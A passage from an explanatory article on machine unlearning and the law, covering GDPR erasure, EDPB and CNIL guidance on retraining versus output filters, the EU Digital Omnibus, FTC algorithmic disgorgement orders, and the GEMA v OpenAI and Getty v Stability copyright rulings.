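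For search engines, the right to be forgotten has meant suppression. In 2019 the EU's highest court ruled that Google had to hide certain results in its search engine's versions for all member states, but not worldwide. As Bogen and colleagues read the ruling, Google did not necessarily have to delete the information from its own storage. The court also accepted imperfect barriers, as long as they seriously discouraged people in the EU from finding the results another way. For an image generator, the closest equivalent would be a filter on its output. But Bogen and colleagues suggest that a filter may not be a relevant remedy for a person whose complaint is that a company trained on her data without consent.

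### The test for an anonymous model

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if, for every person whose data was used in training, there is an insignificant likelihood that somebody will extract personal data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, even by accident. Regulators have to consider every means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. A model fine-tuned to imitate one person's voice can't count as anonymous.

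Suppression alone may not meet this test. The EDPB notes that measures acting on outputs can make data harder to obtain through queries but may do nothing against someone who has the weights.

A certificate for the woman's 100 photographs isn't enough either, because it covers only one forget set, while the test covers everyone. The generator could fail the test even for her, if it can still draw her recognisably because of a friend's wedding album. Private training comes closer, since it limits what the model reveals about every record, and the EDPB lists it among the techniques that regulators should look for. But the EDPB gives no figure for "insignificant". At ε = 1, for example, an attacker who starts from even odds can become up to 73% certain, and a regulator would have to decide whether that is low enough.

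According to the EDPB, passing a test against known attacks shows only that a model resists those attacks, and merely asserting that a model is anonymous does not exempt it from the GDPR. The EDPB says regulators should look for records of who tested the model, when, how and with what results. If they cannot confirm that the company took effective measures, they may conclude that it has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

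If a company's model passes the anonymity test, the EDPB considers that the GDPR would not apply to the model's later operation, even if the company trained it unlawfully. Regulators could still act against the unlawful training. The model may also keep any skill it gained from the data, such as writing better medical letters after training on doctors' letters to their patients. Record removal would take that skill away, but the anonymity test does not require this.

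When a company has used data unlawfully, regulators can fine it, temporarily restrict its use of the data, or order it to erase part of the dataset. If erasing part is not possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, if that is proportionate. The EDPB mentions that a company can offer to retrain the model as a remedy, which could make erasing the model unnecessary.

### Retraining, or a filter in its place

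In *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026), France's regulator, the CNIL, separates requests about training data from requests about the model, and recommends that a company explain which kind it understands a request to be. If the model is not anonymous, the CNIL considers retraining without the person's data the most effective response. A company has one month to respond and can extend this by two months for complex or numerous requests, so it can handle several requests in one retraining. California's consumer privacy law gives a business 45 days, which it can extend to 90.

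When retraining would be disproportionate or take too long, the CNIL recommends measures such as filtering the outputs, either permanently or until the next retraining. It weighs the harm to the person against the cost to the company. In one of its examples, a public figure asks a company to erase her from a language model that accurately describes public figures' roles. Retraining would be very expensive, so the company may in principle refuse. In another, an insurance model reveals the financial settlement of a man's claim, and the company must in principle propose a solution. The CNIL adds that if unlearning techniques improve, companies may have to grant requests they can now refuse.

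The company has to show that its filter is effective and that nobody can circumvent it. Few if any filters could meet this standard if it is taken literally. Because the filter sits outside the model, the CNIL expects the model's provider to make sure that whoever runs the model also uses the filter. Elsewhere, the CNIL suggests placing robust filters around a model to prevent the processing of personal data. This seems more lenient than the EDPB's test, which also covers direct access to the weights.

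The CNIL prefers a general rule, such as replacing all personal names in outputs, to a list of people who have objected. If a chatbot refuses to discuss a private person only when that person has objected, anyone can find out whether someone objected by asking the chatbot about them. Any company that uses such a list should check whether the filter makes membership inference easier.

A person may also have to help find her data in the model, for example by supplying the prompts that produce it. Even then, the output may be a guess, or the system around the model may have retrieved it from the web, in which case changing the weights would not help.

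A company that cannot identify the people in its training data doesn't have to keep the data just to answer such requests. Once it discards the data, it can no longer retrain the model. As described earlier, methods that use only the model and the forget set cannot in general be both certified and useful, so a filter may be the only option left.

### What the EU's digital omnibus would change

The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, but they were still only proposals in late 2026. *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) reported that the part amending the AI Act received final approval in June, and *Daten-Omnibus* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that it has been in force since July. The member states agreed on their position on the rest of the package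 on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They can negotiate with the European Parliament once it has its own position, which is due in February 2027 according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026).

One proposed article would state that companies may train AI on personal data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest". The member states opposed the article in April, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, but KIberblick reports that their October position includes it. People would keep the right to object. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* calls that right largely theoretical once a model has learned from the data, because there is no obvious way to extract one person's contribution. Retraining without that person's data would still remove it, so what an objection achieves would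 depend on when regulators consider retraining proportionate.

White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states also want to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data. If they succeed, the EDPB can continue to treat some model weights as personal data.

Another proposal explicitly ranks removal above suppression for sensitive data, such as information about a person's health or religion. Under the Commission's wording, reproduced by the Council of European Dentists (CED, 2026), a company that finds such data in its training data or its model must remove them. If removal would take disproportionate effort, the company must instead prevent the data from being used to produce outputs or disclosed to third parties.

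According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Commission's main example of disproportionate effort is having to re-engineer the model. Removing data from a large model's weights nearly always means retraining at least part of it, so many companies could probably skip removal and suppress the model's outputs instead.

Cyprus, which chaired the Council's meetings in the first half of 2026, proposed different wording. Under its text, as Agence Europe describes it in *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, the company would have to protect the data against any further processing or any processing for other purposes. If running a model counts as processing the data in its weights, a filter might not satisfy the stricter requirement, protection against any further processing. A presidency paper from the Council of the EU would also limit the exception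 to sensitive data that a company processes incidentally, without having set out to. The think tank CERRE, in *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), recommends making the sequence of avoiding, removing and protecting a duty throughout a model's life.

### When the regulator demands the model itself

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required companies to destroy models. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and promised to delete the photos of users who deactivated their accounts. The FTC alleged that the company kept those photos and used photos from the app to develop face recognition technology. A 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos of deactivated users and any models or algorithms developed, in whole or in part, with face data it had collected from users. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner,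 wrote that the company had to forfeit the fruits of its deception.

A 2022 settlement with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo followed the same pattern. The FTC alleged that their weight-loss app had collected information from young children without properly notifying parents or getting their consent. The companies paid a $1.5 million penalty and had to delete the unlawfully collected data and any algorithms derived from it. Lawyers call this remedy *algorithmic disgorgement*.

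Suppression would not satisfy an order of this kind, because the company would keep everything it had gained from the data. Even certified unlearning might not satisfy it, because a certified method usually starts from the old weights. The company has therefore still developed the resulting model partly with the forbidden data, however small ε is. The orders concern how a model was developed, but a certificate only describes how closely it resembles a model trained without the data. A company would be safest retraining from scratch on data it was allowed to use. Both cases ended in settlements, however, so no court had to decide in a contested case whether the FTC could demand so much.

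The Everalbum case also shows that a false promise of deletion can itself break the law. Under the FTC Act, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, whether or not the company meant it to. The company must also have a reasonable basis for factual claims before it makes them. Suppose the company with the woman's photographs tells her "we have removed your pictures from our AI" when it has only added a filter. A reasonable person would probably take this to mean that the pictures no longer influence the model, and 10,000 clean outputs would not be a reasonable basis for that claim. "Our service now blocks pictures that resemble you" would be much easier to support.

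### Do the weights contain copies?

Copyright law gives owners control over copies of their works. If a model's weights are a copy of a work, blocking the model's outputs leaves that copy in place. In November 2025, two European courts ruled a week apart on whether a model's weights are a copy, and they reached different results.

The German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced largely word for word in response to simple prompts. The regional court ruled that the lyrics were fixed in the models' weights, and that this was a reproduction under copyright law even though the weights store only probabilities. German law lets companies copy works to analyse them, but the court held that this exception does not cover memorised texts that stay in the finished model. The judgment was open to appeal when issued.

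The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the model had been trained in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its claim about the generator's outputs after Stability AI had blocked the prompts in question, so suppression had already given Getty what it wanted on that claim. The main remaining argument was that the model was itself an "infringing copy" which Stability AI had brought into the country. The High Court rejected this because the model did not store or reproduce any of the works. In December 2025, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

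The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the evidence differed. The Munich court inferred that the model contained the lyrics because it had reproduced them, while the London court started from the finding that the weights held no copies. Researchers know of 500 prompts that make an early version of Stable Diffusion reproduce memorised training pictures. By the Munich court's reasoning, the weights of that version might contain copies of those pictures.

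If the Munich court is right, a developer has to remove the memorised text from the weights, and a filter is not enough. But the resulting model doesn't have to match a reference model. If it can no longer reproduce a song, it would presumably be acceptable even if training on that song still made it better at rhyming. A developer could also delete one licensed copy of the lyrics, retrain, and still have the text in the weights because other websites quote it. If the London court is right, the weights are lawful as long as they store no copies, and the disputes will be about how the developer trained the model and what the model produces.

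Under American law, an output infringes only if it is "substantially similar" to the protected expression in a work. Bogen and colleagues point out that no measure of similarity lets a program apply this standard reliably. Copying a colour scheme may infringe one work but not another. A filter therefore can't catch every infringing picture, and a broad one would also block lawful parody. Removing a work from the training data could also prevent fair uses of it. According to Bogen and colleagues, American courts have so far rejected the argument that models are themselves derivative works.

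Retrained models could also serve as evidence in court. An artist has to prove that a developer copied her work, and the developer might reply that a model trained without it produces the same picture. Bogen and colleagues warn against this reasoning, because other copies of her work may remain in the training data. They are nearly as sceptical of the reverse argument, that a different result proves copying, because two models trained on the same data can also differ. Suppose the developer's model produces something like the artist's picture in 5 of 100 attempts, and a model retrained without her work does so in 2. If other runs of the same retraining give anything from 0 to 7, the difference does not prove copying.

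An American court can award damages set by statute or order the destruction of infringing copies. Bogen and colleagues think courts that trust the tests supporting suppression could accept it as a remedy, but want judges to weigh its limits and its effects on lawful material.

### A promise to musicians

Musicians face the same ambiguity in contracts. Houghton (2026), in *Can AI Unlearn Music?*, reports that AI companies assure musicians they can always remove their music from a model later. Chris Castle of the website MusicTechPolicy considers this promise practically fiction. In August 2026 he launched a collection of research that musicians can use to check such claims. He warns that a contract to leave songs out of *future* training does not prove that an existing model has forgotten them. Houghton advises musicians to insist on consent and payment before training begins. He names no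 company and includes no reply from one.

Castle is right about the contract, because a developer can keep a promise about future training by crossing a song off a list, without changing the model it already sells. But "practically fiction" goes too far as a general statement, because retraining from scratch without the songs does remove them. A developer may not pay for that when one musician asks, but a contract could name the songs, the models and a date by which the developer must retrain or withdraw those models. If the musician also wants to prevent songs that sound like hers, she needs a separate promise about outputs, since a retrained model can still learn her style from imitators.

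### How much effort is reasonable?

Almost all of these legal demands depend on how much a company can reasonably do. Bogen and colleagues doubt that unlearning will ever achieve full legal compliance, and recommend that policymakers adjust their expectations of what counts as reasonable best efforts. No method applied to a model can control what people later do with its outputs. The researchers compare generative AI to the personal computer, which people can use to commit fraud or to write a musical.

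For suppression, they expect the law to require reasonable or proportionate effort, judged by how hard it is for testers to extract the information afterwards, as in the experiments described earlier. For removal, they leave it to policymakers and regulators to decide whether faster approximate methods can stand in for retraining. They also mention a view that a privately trained model already protects people well enough, so the developer need not remove anything. More generally, they want anyone who relies on an unlearning method to consider what it is supposed to remove or suppress, what it costs and how well it works. For illegal material such as images of child sexual abuse, they say that removing it from the training data may be necessary but not sufficient.

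This standard is realistic, but it could reward companies that do not prepare. A company that used the sharded training described earlier may need to retrain only one sub-model, and a regulator could reasonably insist that it do so. A competitor that had not prepared would have to retrain from scratch, and could argue that this is disproportionate. The GDPR partly addresses this by also requiring companies to build data protection into their systems from the start. The CNIL already applies this principle to the difficulty of identifying people in training data, and a regulator could extend it to the cost of retraining.
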